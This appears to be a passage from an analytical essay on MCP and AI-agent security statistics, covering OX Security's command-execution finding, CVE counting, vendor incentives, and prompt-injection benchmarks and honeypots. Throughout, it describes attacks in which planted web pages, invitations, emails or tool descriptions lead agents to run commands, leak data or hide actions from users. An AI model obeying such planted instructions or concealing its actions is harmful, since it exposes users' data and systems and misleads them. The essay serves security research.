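In April 2026 OX published the MCP finding that had received the most attention that year, about the official programming kits that Anthropic publishes for MCP. A local server such as the dental practice's needs something to start it, so each kit has a function that takes a command (for example "python", followed by the name of the server's file), runs it, and returns a connection to the server. The function runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the command has run.

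This is harmless while the developer writes the command. It becomes dangerous when a product lets strangers supply it. OX found several ways for an attacker to do so. LangFlow and others offered the command as a setting. Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, accepted only a few approved commands, but one of them, npx, can run any other command, so OX bypassed the list in one step. LettaAI's page offered only remote servers, but OX altered the request in transit to ask for a local one. In the code editor Windsurf, hidden instructions in a web page could make the AI agent add an attacker's command to its settings, where it ran immediately.

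OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* announced "10 CVEs Issued". Its table lists ten products but nine different CVE numbers, because CVE-2026-33224 appears for both Bisheng and an image-making program called Jaaz. The advisory gives Jaaz CVE-2026-30616 and has numbers for Flowise and the chatbot platform LangBot, bringing the total to 12 CVEs.

The total could be much smaller or larger without any change to the software. The advisory has 17 entries, five of them without a CVE number. It also lists five CVEs that other researchers had reported earlier for the same weakness, and 13 projects whose maintainers rejected OX's report, including Anthropic, LangChain, Google's Gemini-CLI and NVIDIA's agent toolkit. If every one of these had received a separate number, there would be 35. There might have been only one if Anthropic had accepted that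 the kits were at fault and a CNA had treated everything else as a consequence.

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, arguing that the kits' way of starting local servers is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it. A reader who develops agent software made a similar defence in response to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The reader argued that the kits exist to start programs on the user's machine, and that if an attacker controls both the command and the program it starts, restricting the command achieves little because the attacker can put the hostile code in the program.

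OX answers that a small change in the kits would have protected every product built on them. It suggested that developers set a list of permitted commands in advance, or that the kits refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer turns on an option whose name states the danger. OX's own attack on Flowise shows how weak a list of permitted program names can be. A list of complete commands would be harder to get around. The warning option wouldn't stop a careless developer, but with it a dozen teams would have known what they were about to do.

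I think Anthropic is right that the flaw is in the products that use the kits unsafely, and OX is right that the kits make this flaw too easy to create. Developers can use the kits safely, as OX's example of intended use shows, so under the CVE rules each product that uses them unsafely gets its own number. OX offers its ten CVEs as the measure of one root flaw in the kits. If CNAs had agreed that the flaw was in the kits, they would probably have assigned far fewer.

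The total also depended on what counted as the user's own choice. OX found that Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini-CLI could be led to change their MCP settings too, but these ask the user to approve the change at least once. Their makers don't consider that a vulnerability, but OX objects that the user may approve the change without knowing what it contains. Of this group, only Windsurf, which needed no approval, got a CVE number from OX's research.

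The estimate of up to 200,000 affected installations is much less well supported than the CVEs. OX's post gives "7,000+ publicly accessible servers" and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total", but doesn't explain how it got from the first figure to the second, which is about 29 times larger. A publicly accessible server is vulnerable here only if its owner also runs a product that lets an outsider choose the command, and OX doesn't report testing the 7,000 for that. It ran commands on six live platforms and found the 915 copies of LangFlow.

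Some accounts then dropped the qualifications on this number. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a later summary for managers, lists "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a minimum and installations that might be vulnerable into servers open to the internet. Tom's Hardware put 200,000 AI servers at risk in its headline but kept the "up to" in the article. The Hacker News (2026) quoted OX's statement that the flaw allows attackers to run commands on "any system running a vulnerable MCP implementation", which is true but doesn't establish how many implementations are vulnerable.

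### When AI does the searching

AI agents can now search thousands of repositories for flaws, which human researchers never had time to do. Trend Micro's sweep yielded 93 confirmed flaws from one sample, ten times as many as Dumbris listed for the whole ecosystem in a quarter. The estimate for all its findings, about 610 flaws, is 12 times the largest of the MCP totals above. If Trend Micro reported all of them and got a CVE number for each, the count for MCP would rise sharply, even though those flaws were in the code before the sweep began.

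A simple model shows how a count can rise while software improves. Suppose MCP servers contain 1,000 flaws, programmers add 50 a year, and researchers find and fix 5% of the flaws present each year. They find 50, programmers add 50, and nothing changes. Then researchers start using AI and find 40% a year. If $N_t$ is the number of flaws present in year $t$, $h$ the share found and $u$ the number added, then

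$$N_{t+1} = (1-h)\,N_t + u.$$

| Year | Flaws present | Found, fixed and given a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 650 | 260 |
| 3 | 440 | 176 |
| 4 | 314 | 126 |
| Eventually | 125 | 50 |

The CVE count rises eightfold in the first year, and the servers end that year safer than they have ever been. After some years the count is back at 50, although the servers have only an eighth as many flaws as they did at the start. Once the system settles, the number of flaws found each year equals the number added, regardless of what share is found. A steady count therefore reflects how fast programmers add flaws and doesn't show how many are left.

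In practice, some flaws are much harder to find than others, repairs introduce new mistakes, and many maintainers of small MCP servers never fix anything, so publishing a flaw can leave users worse off. AI also writes code, and Trend Micro reports that repositories with signs of AI-written code are over-represented among those with confirmed flaws, so $u$ may be rising as well as $h$. The totals alone can't separate the two, which is another reason to date each flaw to the change that introduced it.

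AI-driven searches can also add entries that shouldn't be there. If someone had sent all 2,287 findings in Trend Micro's sample to CNAs, more than 2,100 of them would have been unconfirmed. How many became CVEs would depend on how carefully each CNA checked them, and the tenfold rise in the Linux kernel's total shows how much an issuer's policy can affect the count.

### What CVE counts are good for

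CVE records work best for their original purpose, which is to let people refer to the same flaw and fix it. If the dental practice runs LiteLLM, it can learn from CVE-2026-30623 that version 1.83.7 repairs a known flaw. For that purpose, the accuracy of each record matters more than the total. A Jaaz user who looked up the CVE number that OX's main post gives for Jaaz would find a flaw in Bisheng. A LangFlow user whose software checks for known CVEs would get no warning about OX's finding, because it has no CVE number.

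Counts can also track one product over time if the same CNA applies the same rules and about the same number of people search about equally hard with similar tools. A company that reviews its own MCP server the same way every quarter could learn something from a falling number of new flaws. The Linux kernel's totals for 2023 and 2024 can't be compared this way because the issuer changed. Neither can MCP's totals for 2025 and 2026, because far more researchers were looking in 2026 and some used AI agents.

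Comparing products by their CVE totals is even riskier. A project with no CVEs may have excellent code, no users looking for flaws, or a maintainer who doesn't answer reports. Of the ten products in OX's table, three had repaired the flaw, one had added a warning and six were marked only as "Reported". The time between a report and a repair, which is easy to measure in LangFlow's case, is probably more useful to a prospective user than the number of CVEs.

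## How do the interests of publishers shape the figures?

Many of the companies that count flaws in agent software also sell protection against them. This affects what they choose to count and how they describe it, though it doesn't make their counts wrong. Other publishers have interests too, and some gain from a low number.

### Who publishes, and what they gain

Scanner vendors have an interest in high figures, which give customers a reason to buy scanners. Enkrypt AI scanned 1,000 servers and, according to Kumar, reported critical vulnerabilities in 33% of them. The company argues that generic code analysis "just doesn't cut it" and that MCP needs tools that understand how agents behave. Kumar's article, a collection of such statistics, ends by recommending a certification course from the company that published it.

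Exposure-rating firms tell companies which of their systems are open to the internet, so a large count of open servers advertises the firms' service. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported Bitsight's count of roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation.

Registries and protocol owners gain from low figures but seldom publish any. Kumar notes that no registry gives the share of its servers that have been audited. Protocol owners also influence other people's totals when they decide whether a reported problem is a flaw. OX Security tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a malicious MCP server that first asked for a harmless file. The user approved the request with "always allow". The server then asked for a sensitive file and got it without another prompt to the user. Anthropic replied that this is the documented effect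 of "always allow", as Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. A count of flaws would therefore include this behaviour under OX's definition but not under Anthropic's.

Academics need results that journals and conferences will accept, and a large sample or a newly named threat helps them get published. Independent researchers can build a reputation and promote their own tools, as Khan does in *I Scanned 35 MCP Servers for Security Vulnerabilities. 62% Had Issues*.

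News sites need readers, which can encourage headlines that are stronger than the findings. ITPro covered Backslash Security's study of 7,000 servers under the headline *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities*. Muncaster, writing about the same study, reports that around 70 servers (1%) had severe flaws and that anyone on the same local network could reach hundreds of others. Some sites also publish text written by vendors. The head of OX's research team wrote *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) for The Hacker News, and a note at the end calls it a contribution from a "valued partner".

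### Choices that raise a figure honestly

Companies usually measure the problems they know how to solve. Astrix found that 53% of MCP servers rely on long-lived keys or tokens and only 8.5% use OAuth. Alongside the research, it released a free tool for handling such secrets. The percentages may be exactly right, but a company with a different product would have measured a different problem and directed public concern there instead.

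The choice of population and threshold matters as much. The Hacker News article is presented as an account of what OX found "inside" 15,465 public servers. OX reduced these to 5,095 distinct hostnames and looked up where each one led, so its percentages describe hostnames, not the servers' code. The largest percentage is the 15.6% of hostnames, about 795, that lead to machines outside the United States, and only 37 of those are in China or Russia. Whether foreign hosting is a risk depends on where the customer is, and for a customer in France most of the remaining 84% would be foreign. The smallest finding may be the most dangerous, because six hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could buy for a few dollars.

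Leaving out the denominator has a similar effect. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, reported a 540% increase in prompt-injection vulnerabilities, according to Kumar. Over the same period, organisations' adoption of its AI programmes grew by 270%. If both figures are increases in number, there were 6.4 times as many reports from 3.7 times as many programmes, or about 1.7 times as many per programme.

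Unpublished results are the hardest to correct for. *A tale of two cybers* (2020), a study of public reports on hacking campaigns, found that security firms prioritize high-end threats to prominent victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford their services. The study concludes that this reporting works "as much as advertising as intelligence".

A filter like that can raise a figure even when every result is honest. Suppose ten companies each scan 35 servers, the size of Khan's sample, from a population in which their scanner flags 30%. Chance alone would typically move each company's share by

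$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{35}} \approx 7.7 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the highest of the ten would be about 42% on average. If only the company with the most striking result publishes, readers will see 42%.

### How one answer becomes ten billion dollars

People drew confident totals from weak data in computer security long before there were AI agents. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined estimates of the money lost to online crime. Most of these estimates came from asking people what they had lost. If 1,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one unverified claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national total.

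Errors in survey answers about losses don't cancel out. A person can understate a loss only down to zero but can overstate it without limit, so a few exaggerations outweigh many small understatements. In 2006, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission excluded two implausible answers from a survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. The Commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either losses from identity theft fell by two thirds and then recovered, or the estimates were mostly noise.

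Many figures about agents also come from surveys. Kumar quotes one in which 88% of organisations reported a confirmed or suspected AI agent incident in the past year. Florêncio and Herley explain why such a share can be too high even if everybody tells the truth. If $v$ is the true share of organisations with an incident, and those organisations are $r$ times as likely to answer as the rest, the survey will find

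$$\frac{rv}{rv + (1 - v)}.$$

With $r = 5$, a true share of 2% becomes 9%, and a true share of 59% becomes 88%. Nobody knows $r$ for this survey. The answer also depends on how many of the incidents were only suspected.

Scans of servers avoid part of this problem. Each server is either flagged or not, so no single server can dominate a percentage the way one claimed loss can dominate an average. But scanners raise false alarms, which distort the results as made-up answers distort a survey. Florêncio and Herley point out that if 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% habitually lie, up to half of those who report being victims may be lying.

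### From "prone to" to "vulnerable"

One of the most repeated figures about MCP is that 82% of 2,614 implementations are vulnerable to path traversal. In a path traversal attack, someone supplies a file name such as "../../passwords" to reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to stay in.

The figure comes from the security company Endor Labs. In *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, a post on the company's site, Kennedy (2026) writes that 82% "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal", and does not call them "vulnerable". The dental practice's calendar server uses such an operation if it saves Friday's appointments to a file, but it has a flaw only if an outsider can influence the file's name or location and the code doesn't check them.

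Kennedy credits the figure to the company's annual report, *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025). The report's web page describes an analysis of 10,663 repositories and says that 82% of MCP servers use "sensitive APIs", meaning functions that need careful handling. Neither page explains how the 2,614 servers were chosen. If they were among the 10,663 repositories, the 82% is about 2,140 servers, or 20% of the repositories.

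The newsletter Resilient Cyber (2025) described the report's finding on path traversal without giving a percentage. The 82% figure later appeared on the technology site CloudTweaks (2026), in the incident list *MCP CVEs Q1 2026*, on the security blog Patch Day Alert, and in Dumbris's essay *The State of MCP Security 2026* (2026). Kumar and Blaine also used it.

| Page | Wording | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
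| Plate and Compagna | "use sensitive APIs that require careful security controls" | their own analysis |
| Resilient Cyber | "prone to weaknesses such as Path Traversal" (no percentage) | Endor Labs |
| Kennedy | "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal" | Endor Labs |
| CloudTweaks | "use file system operations prone to path traversal" | Endor Labs |
| Blaine | "were vulnerable to path traversal" | nobody |
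| *MCP CVEs Q1 2026* | "were vulnerable to path traversal" | nobody |
| Dumbris | "were vulnerable to path traversal" | PipeLab |
| Patch Day Alert | "use file operations prone to path traversal" | PipeLab |
| Kumar, main text | "use file operations prone to path traversal" | Endor Labs |
| Kumar, summary | up to 82% "carry exploitable flaws" | "independent scans" |

PipeLab, which also publishes MCP statistics, seems to have repeated the figure in its own report. Patch Day Alert credits PipeLab and keeps the words "prone to", so Dumbris probably introduced the stronger wording. Dumbris also credits PipeLab with finding 24,008 exposed secrets, but Kumar attributes that finding to the security company GitGuardian. Blaine says 36.7% of the same 2,614 servers were open to another kind of attack, but Kumar attributes that result to BlueRock Security and says it was based on more than 7,000 servers.

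Most of these mistakes look like the result of haste. "Vulnerable" is shorter than "use file system operations prone to", and a writer in a hurry may not notice that the meaning differs. Still, the mistakes all made the claim stronger than the original, and the errors in the surveys Florêncio and Herley studied also went in one direction.

### A study that searches don't find

One website summarises a paper called *Quantifying the MCP Supply Chain* (2026), which it attributes to researchers at Stanford and the security company Snyk. They supposedly scanned 200,073 public MCP servers on npm and PyPI, the main catalogues of JavaScript and Python packages, and found that 14.3% had tool descriptions open to hijacking. Searches for the title and for the preprint number the website gives turn up no such paper.

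The total is hard to believe, though that doesn't prove somebody invented it. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes an index of 74,101 MCP servers, of which only 5,143 were on npm or PyPI in September 2026. The index surely misses some, but it would have to miss 97% of the servers on those registries for the total of 200,073 to be right. The website also calls the paper the first large-scale study of its kind, although Li and Gao had published a large study the year before, as had Guo and colleagues. The 200K in its headline may echo OX's figure of "up to 200,000" vulnerable installations, which was in the news a month earlier.

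The summary gives authors, a date, a table of percentages and advice for practitioners, so a hurried writer could easily copy the 14.3% from it and cite the paper instead of the website. The next writer would then see an apparently academic source, with no sign that nobody along the way had read the paper.

### Low figures from vendors, raw ones from academics

Publishers' interests don't fully explain the figures. Many cases don't fit the pattern of vendors publishing the highest figures and academics the most careful ones. For example, Trend Micro reported that only 4.1% of the flaws its AI agent found were exploitable, and Censys warned readers that its scan had been running for four days.

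Munio, which makes a scanner, tested 763 servers and reported that 82% of its findings were about untidy definitions or were only informational. It also warned that its sample was skewed because it could connect only to servers without a login. Veritensor, another scanner maker, found at least one security risk in 125 of 2,023 servers, a surprisingly low share for a company to use in promoting its scanner. Even so, the title of its article, *Security Audit Finds RCE Risks in 6.2% of MCP Servers* (2026), overstates the result. RCE means that an attacker can run code on the machine, but the 6.2% also includes problems such as passwords left in the code.

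Schipper, who built both the index of 74,101 servers and its scanner, distinguishes between what a record proves, what a third party reports and what the scanner infers. More than half of the scanner's 45,525 findings match a single pattern of the lowest severity. The site shows "insufficient evidence" for 1,944 servers that would otherwise have received a good grade without the scanner having read their code. Admitting a scanner's limits can also help its maker's business, because it sets the scanner apart from others.

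Academics sometimes pass on raw scanner output. Li and Gao's tool flagged 833 servers, and they call these "vulnerable MCP servers". Schipper, a critic of careless scanner figures with nothing to gain from an error, gives the number as 833 out of 67,057, which is the wrong denominator because the tool ran on only part of that collection.

Dark Reading (2013) compared counts of software flaws for 2012, and the source of the data explains the gap between them better than any publisher's interest in a large number. The two lowest totals, 5,281 and 5,291, came from the security vendors Sourcefire and Symantec, which both used the US government's database. The highest, 9,184, came from the Open Source Vulnerability Database, whose staff searched for reports that the others didn't have.

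For MCP, the comparison that comes closest to fair is between Endor Labs and Guo and colleagues, because both searched code for sensitive functions. Endor Labs, the vendor, found functions related to code injection in 67% of its 2,614 servers and functions related to command injection in 34%. Guo and colleagues found them in 18% (1,482) and 17% (1,410) of 8,060 servers. The vendor's figures are two to nearly four times as high, as we would expect if commercial interest pushed them up. But the two teams may have searched for different functions, and Endor Labs' servers may be larger or more complex programs.

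Publishers with different interests also use different tools, populations and definitions, so any pattern found by sorting all the published estimates by type of publisher would be suggestive at most. To isolate the effect of interest, several publishers would have to apply one definition to the same list of servers.

### What a reader can check in five minutes

Readers can check what a figure measures by finding the page that first published it and looking at the verb. Searching for a percentage together with its sample size, such as "82%" and "2,614", often leads to that page. "Use", "match" and "flagged" describe code or alerts. A claim that something is "vulnerable" should come with an account of how somebody confirmed it, ideally with the number of cases that a person checked by hand.

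A percentage can also be checked by converting it to a number of servers. Khan's 62% of 35 is 21.7 servers, and the nearest whole number, 22, is 63%. This error is harmless, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 77%. According to Khan's text, the 35 include client configurations as well as servers, but the title doesn't mention the configurations.

The method behind a figure should be on the same page or one click away. Endor Labs asks for contact details before it sends its report, so a reader can't quickly find out how it chose the 2,614. According to OX's article, its servers came from five registries, but Muncaster names three, and a reader would need the full report to learn which is right. Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring surveys that don't disclose their method, and discarding loss estimates that give an average without a median or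 some other sign of how concentrated the losses are.

A figure that comes from a paper should be checked in the paper itself. If a search for the paper's title finds only pages that describe the paper, the figure shouldn't be used.

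## What do counts of flawed software miss about agents?

Suppose the developer of the dental practice's calendar server fixes it so that an event title can no longer reach the shell. A stranger can still send the practice an invitation whose text tells the AI agent to email Friday's billing list to an outside address. The calendar server correctly passes on the text, and the email tool correctly sends the agent's message. The harm comes from the model, which reads the invitation alongside the receptionist's request and may follow the instructions in both. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

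Such an attack rarely produces a CVE number, because a CVE needs a product with a flaw that somebody can fix. The code editor Windsurf got one only because it ran an attacker's command without asking the user. In the *Poster Archive* of AI Village, the AI section of the hacker conference DEF CON, Akdag describes a five-stage attack that extracted the hidden instructions and tool definitions of a company's support chatbot without relying on any CVE. Code scanners don't help much either. Koc and colleagues distinguish between a skill's files, the tools it calls and what the agent does when it runs, and acknowledge that none of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes what the agent does.

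Tools that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. The security company Rapid7 found most of the MCP servers it studied to be low risk individually, but warns that an attacker could use a tool that fetches web pages and a tool that writes files together to plant content on a computer. The combination can even span two agents. In another AI Village poster, Yildirim and Kultekin gave one agent a poisoned tool description, which made it write a message into a shared channel such as Slack. A second agent read the message during its normal work and, in 21 of 26 tests, made a tool call that nobody had asked for.

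### Where the 92% comes from

The best-known figure for this kind of risk comes from Pynt (2025), which sells API security. It examined 281 popular MCP servers and put the risk of exploitation at 9% with one server, 36% with two, 52% with three and 92% with ten. VentureBeat reported the ten-server figure as "a 92% probability of exploitation".

Pynt examined only the properties of individual servers. It found that 72% offered a powerful action, such as running code or writing files, and that 13% took in text from untrusted sources, such as emails or web pages. It rated the 9% with both properties as high risk. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Pynt estimated the figures for several servers and didn't disclose the formula.

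If each server independently had a 9% chance of being dangerous, ten servers would give 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. Pynt's higher figure must also count dangerous pairs, in which one server brings in an attacker's text and another has the powerful action. The published numbers can be reproduced exactly by drawing servers at random and treating 13%, 72% and 9% as three separate groups, which leaves 6% of servers with neither property. With two servers, there is a 17% chance that at least one has both properties by itself, and a further 19% chance that one comes from the 13% group and the other from the 72% group. That makes 36%. For $n$ servers the formula is

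$$1 - 0.78^n - 0.19^n + 0.06^n,$$

because 78% of servers take in no untrusted text, 19% have no powerful action, and the last term corrects for subtracting the servers with neither property twice.

But Pynt describes the 9% as servers that "combined both above traits", so they should already be counted in both the 13% and the 72%. In that case, 87% of servers take in no untrusted text, 28% have no powerful action and 24% have neither trait, so the risk grows much more slowly.

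| Servers | Pynt | Independent 9% risks | Three separate groups | 9% included in the 13% and 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | over 70% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

The match in the fourth column is too close to be a coincidence, so Pynt probably counted the 9% twice. If so, the figure for ten servers should have been 75%.

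Even 75% would be the chance that a random set of servers contains both ingredients, which is very different from the chance that somebody exploits them. People also don't choose servers at random. A programmer's agent may be able to read web pages and run commands before its owner has installed any MCP server, while ten servers for looking up weather and train times might never include a powerful action. Pynt attacked some real set-ups, and in one case a crafted email led an agent to run code. Those attacks show that the combination can be dangerous, but not how often it is, which depends on how often an agent follows instructions in the text it reads.

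### The same model in four frameworks

An agent's model runs inside a framework, software that controls what the model sees and carries out its tool calls. Callahan's *SADF* (2026) describes tests that Julie Brunias presented at DEF CON 34 in August 2026, in which attacks on the same model, Claude Sonnet, succeeded 11.9% of the time in CrewAI, 18.1% in LangChain, 20.0% in AutoGen and 31.1% in SmolAgents. The original source is a code repository, also called *SADF* (Synthetic Agent Deception Framework), which contains 32 attacks, each run 20 times per framework against simulated tools. Callahan relays the explanation that SmolAgents' rate is high because it feeds the results of intermediate steps back to the model, which gives the model more chances to read planted text.

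The 640 runs per framework repeat the same 32 attacks, and the gap between 11.9% and 31.1% amounts to about six attacks. Without any framework, 5 of the 32 attacks (15.6%) succeeded against the model in a single pass. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 7% to 32%, which includes the rates for all four frameworks. The repository contains earlier results labeled as fabricated, with a statement that no submission cites them. It also has logs for the current runs, but nobody else appears to have repeated the tests.

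*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025), an earlier comparison, put two of the frameworks in the opposite order. Agents built with AutoGen refused 52.3% of attacks, and those built with CrewAI refused 30.8%. That test covered five older models and 13 attack scenarios, with 65 cases per framework. An agent can also fail to carry out an attack without refusing it, so refusal rates don't show exactly how often agents were compromised. Together, the two tests are better evidence that the choice of framework matters than they are for any ranking of frameworks.

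*Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (TechTalks, 2026) describes a test in which Lasso Security varied the framework of the *attacking* agent. Across 1,000 runs, the two frameworks had almost identical overall success rates. But one model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded 22 times in one framework and once in the other, where a translation layer cut its conversations short after a single turn. A researcher who looked only at the success rates could mistake this compatibility fault for better security.

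How attacks are scored can affect the measured success rate more than the framework does. Safety-trained models often quote an attack while refusing it, so a simple text search counts the refusal as a success. In *SADF*, such a search gave success rates of 90% to 100% for Claude models. Filtering out refusals lowered the rates to 22% for Claude Haiku and 16% for Claude Sonnet. Lasso's attacking agents reported a 42% success rate when they graded themselves, but the true rate was 25%. Even careful scoring methods give different results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 21,532 undefended runs, a language model classed 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a set of fixed rules classed 15.4% as successful.

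### How hard and how often the attacker tries

A public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, shows how much a success rate depends on its denominator. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email tells it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also left it out of its reply to the user.

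Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rates are also lower because an attempt had to hide the attack to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

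The success rate of repeated attacks on an agent can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's own tests that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the rate would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and almost 100% soon after. It didn't because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, every attack on the same model failed.

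Attack success depends on the attacker's skill as well as its persistence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested attacks run by up to 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied whatever worked best. In each of the 100 scenarios, the planted text asked for something unrelated to the user's task. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and the reply tells the agent to log a patient's blood pressure. The target model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320.

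These rates are probably higher than for the product people use, because the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The requests were also harmless, so the model couldn't reject them as dangerous. In a separate test, the team broke into Gemini 3.6 Flash six times on 80 older scenarios, using a different attacking model and 25 attempts, with Google's outer defences on. They had beaten that model in 99 of 100 scenarios with the strongest attacker, 320 attempts and no outer defences.

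Scores on fixed tests have meanwhile improved considerably. The Decoder reports that attackers got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of Gray Swan's tests within 15 attempts, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. By the Wilson interval, zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, and that limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. Gray Swan repeated its competition through August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also organised a larger contest against agents as companies actually deploy them.

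A tester can also raise the attack success rate by choosing which attacks to replay. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, people made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models and succeeded over 60,000 times, about 3%. The researchers then built a benchmark from the attacks, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

Outside a laboratory, an attacker seldom gets 320 tries at one victim's agent with feedback after each. But anyone can practice on a copy of the same model and then send the best attempt to many people. At a 0.5% success rate, an email sent to 10,000 agents would work about 50 times. Dziemian and colleagues caution that their attackers could see the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call they needed, so real success rates per attempt should be lower.

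### Scans and decoys

To learn whether anyone is attacking agents, researchers read server logs and set up honeypots. In July 2026, Santander Pelaez examined 14 days of logs from one small web host for *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (2026). Computers at 49 addresses had sent the host the MCP handshake, although it ran no MCP server. Others had requested files where AI coding assistants store passwords.

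Censys and Padilla send the same handshake to find servers, and their scans look the same in a log as an attacker's. Requests for password files are much harder to explain as research, though this host had nothing to steal.

The best evidence of how many visitors go further comes from an MCP decoy that required no login, which researchers ran between May and July 2026. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises the results. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them communicated using MCP, and 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Attackers later used three stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models on it.

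About 4% of the sources that used the protocol attacked. At the same rate, about two of Santander Pelaez's 49 addresses would have attacked the host if it had been running an open MCP server. Counting all 49 as attackers would then overstate the number by a factor of about 25.

The number of attacks seems to be growing. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found no targeted attacks on its MCP decoys in late 2025. On the 2026 decoy, tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. A few people may still account for that increase, since a single attacker can run hundreds of commands.

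Session counts are an even less reliable guide to the number of attackers. GreyNoise Labs' *Weekly OAST (Well-known Out-of-band Interaction Domains) Report* (2026) counted 30,165 sessions in one week of January, all from 64 addresses, and a single address produced the burst of command-injection attempts on MCP servers. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* describes two campaigns that accounted for 91,403 sessions on GreyNoise's decoys for Ollama, a program for running AI models.

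Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 "attack sessions" in 40 days. Techzine reports that by the end of January, reconnaissance aimed at MCP servers made up 60% of this attack traffic. Reconnaissance may well be preparation for an attack, but counting it as one inflates the number of attacks.

Decoys also miss many attacks. They attract people who scan the whole internet, but an attacker targeting one company has no reason to visit them. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains that its researchers spread decoys across cloud providers and regions partly to tell broad scanning from targeted activity. An internet decoy also can't stand in for a local server like the dental practice's calendar, and nobody sends it invitations with hidden instructions. But attackers do try prompt injection on AI services they can reach directly, as Wiz's *Inside 90 days of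 attacks on AI infrastructure* found on its own decoys.

A decoy's design also limits how far an attack can go. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of decoy AI servers, recorded no attempts to gain wider rights or move to other machines. But the decoys' credentials didn't work and the set-up didn't cover movement between machines, so the zeros for those stages are missing data.

### Exploited flaws and known victims

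Official lists of exploited flaws are stricter than decoy counts, but they cover only flaws with CVE numbers. The US government's catalogue also requires reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. It has included one flaw in LangFlow, CVE-2025-3248, since May 2025. It couldn't list the LangFlow flaw that OX Security reported, which has no CVE number, even if attackers were using it every day. The catalogue would also never list an agent for obeying a planted email.

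Even a thorough investigation may not tie an attack to one flaw. Microsoft (2026) investigated the compromise of a LiteLLM gateway and has high confidence that the attackers probably came in through the gateway's exposed interface. It names CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in the part that tests MCP servers, as a relevant path. Exploiting that flaw alone requires a login, but attackers can get around the requirement by combining it with a second flaw. Microsoft doesn't state that the attackers used either one, so a careful count of exploited CVEs would leave out this confirmed break-in.

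Incident records have the opposite weakness, because they include only attacks that a victim noticed. Mittwald's attackers went undetected for eight days. According to VentureBeat, somebody added one line to postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. The emails still arrived as usual, so users had even less sign of an attack. Prompt injection can be just as hard to notice, since a manipulated agent may give its user an ordinary summary. If the user later discovers the damage, it may be recorded as an employee's mistake.

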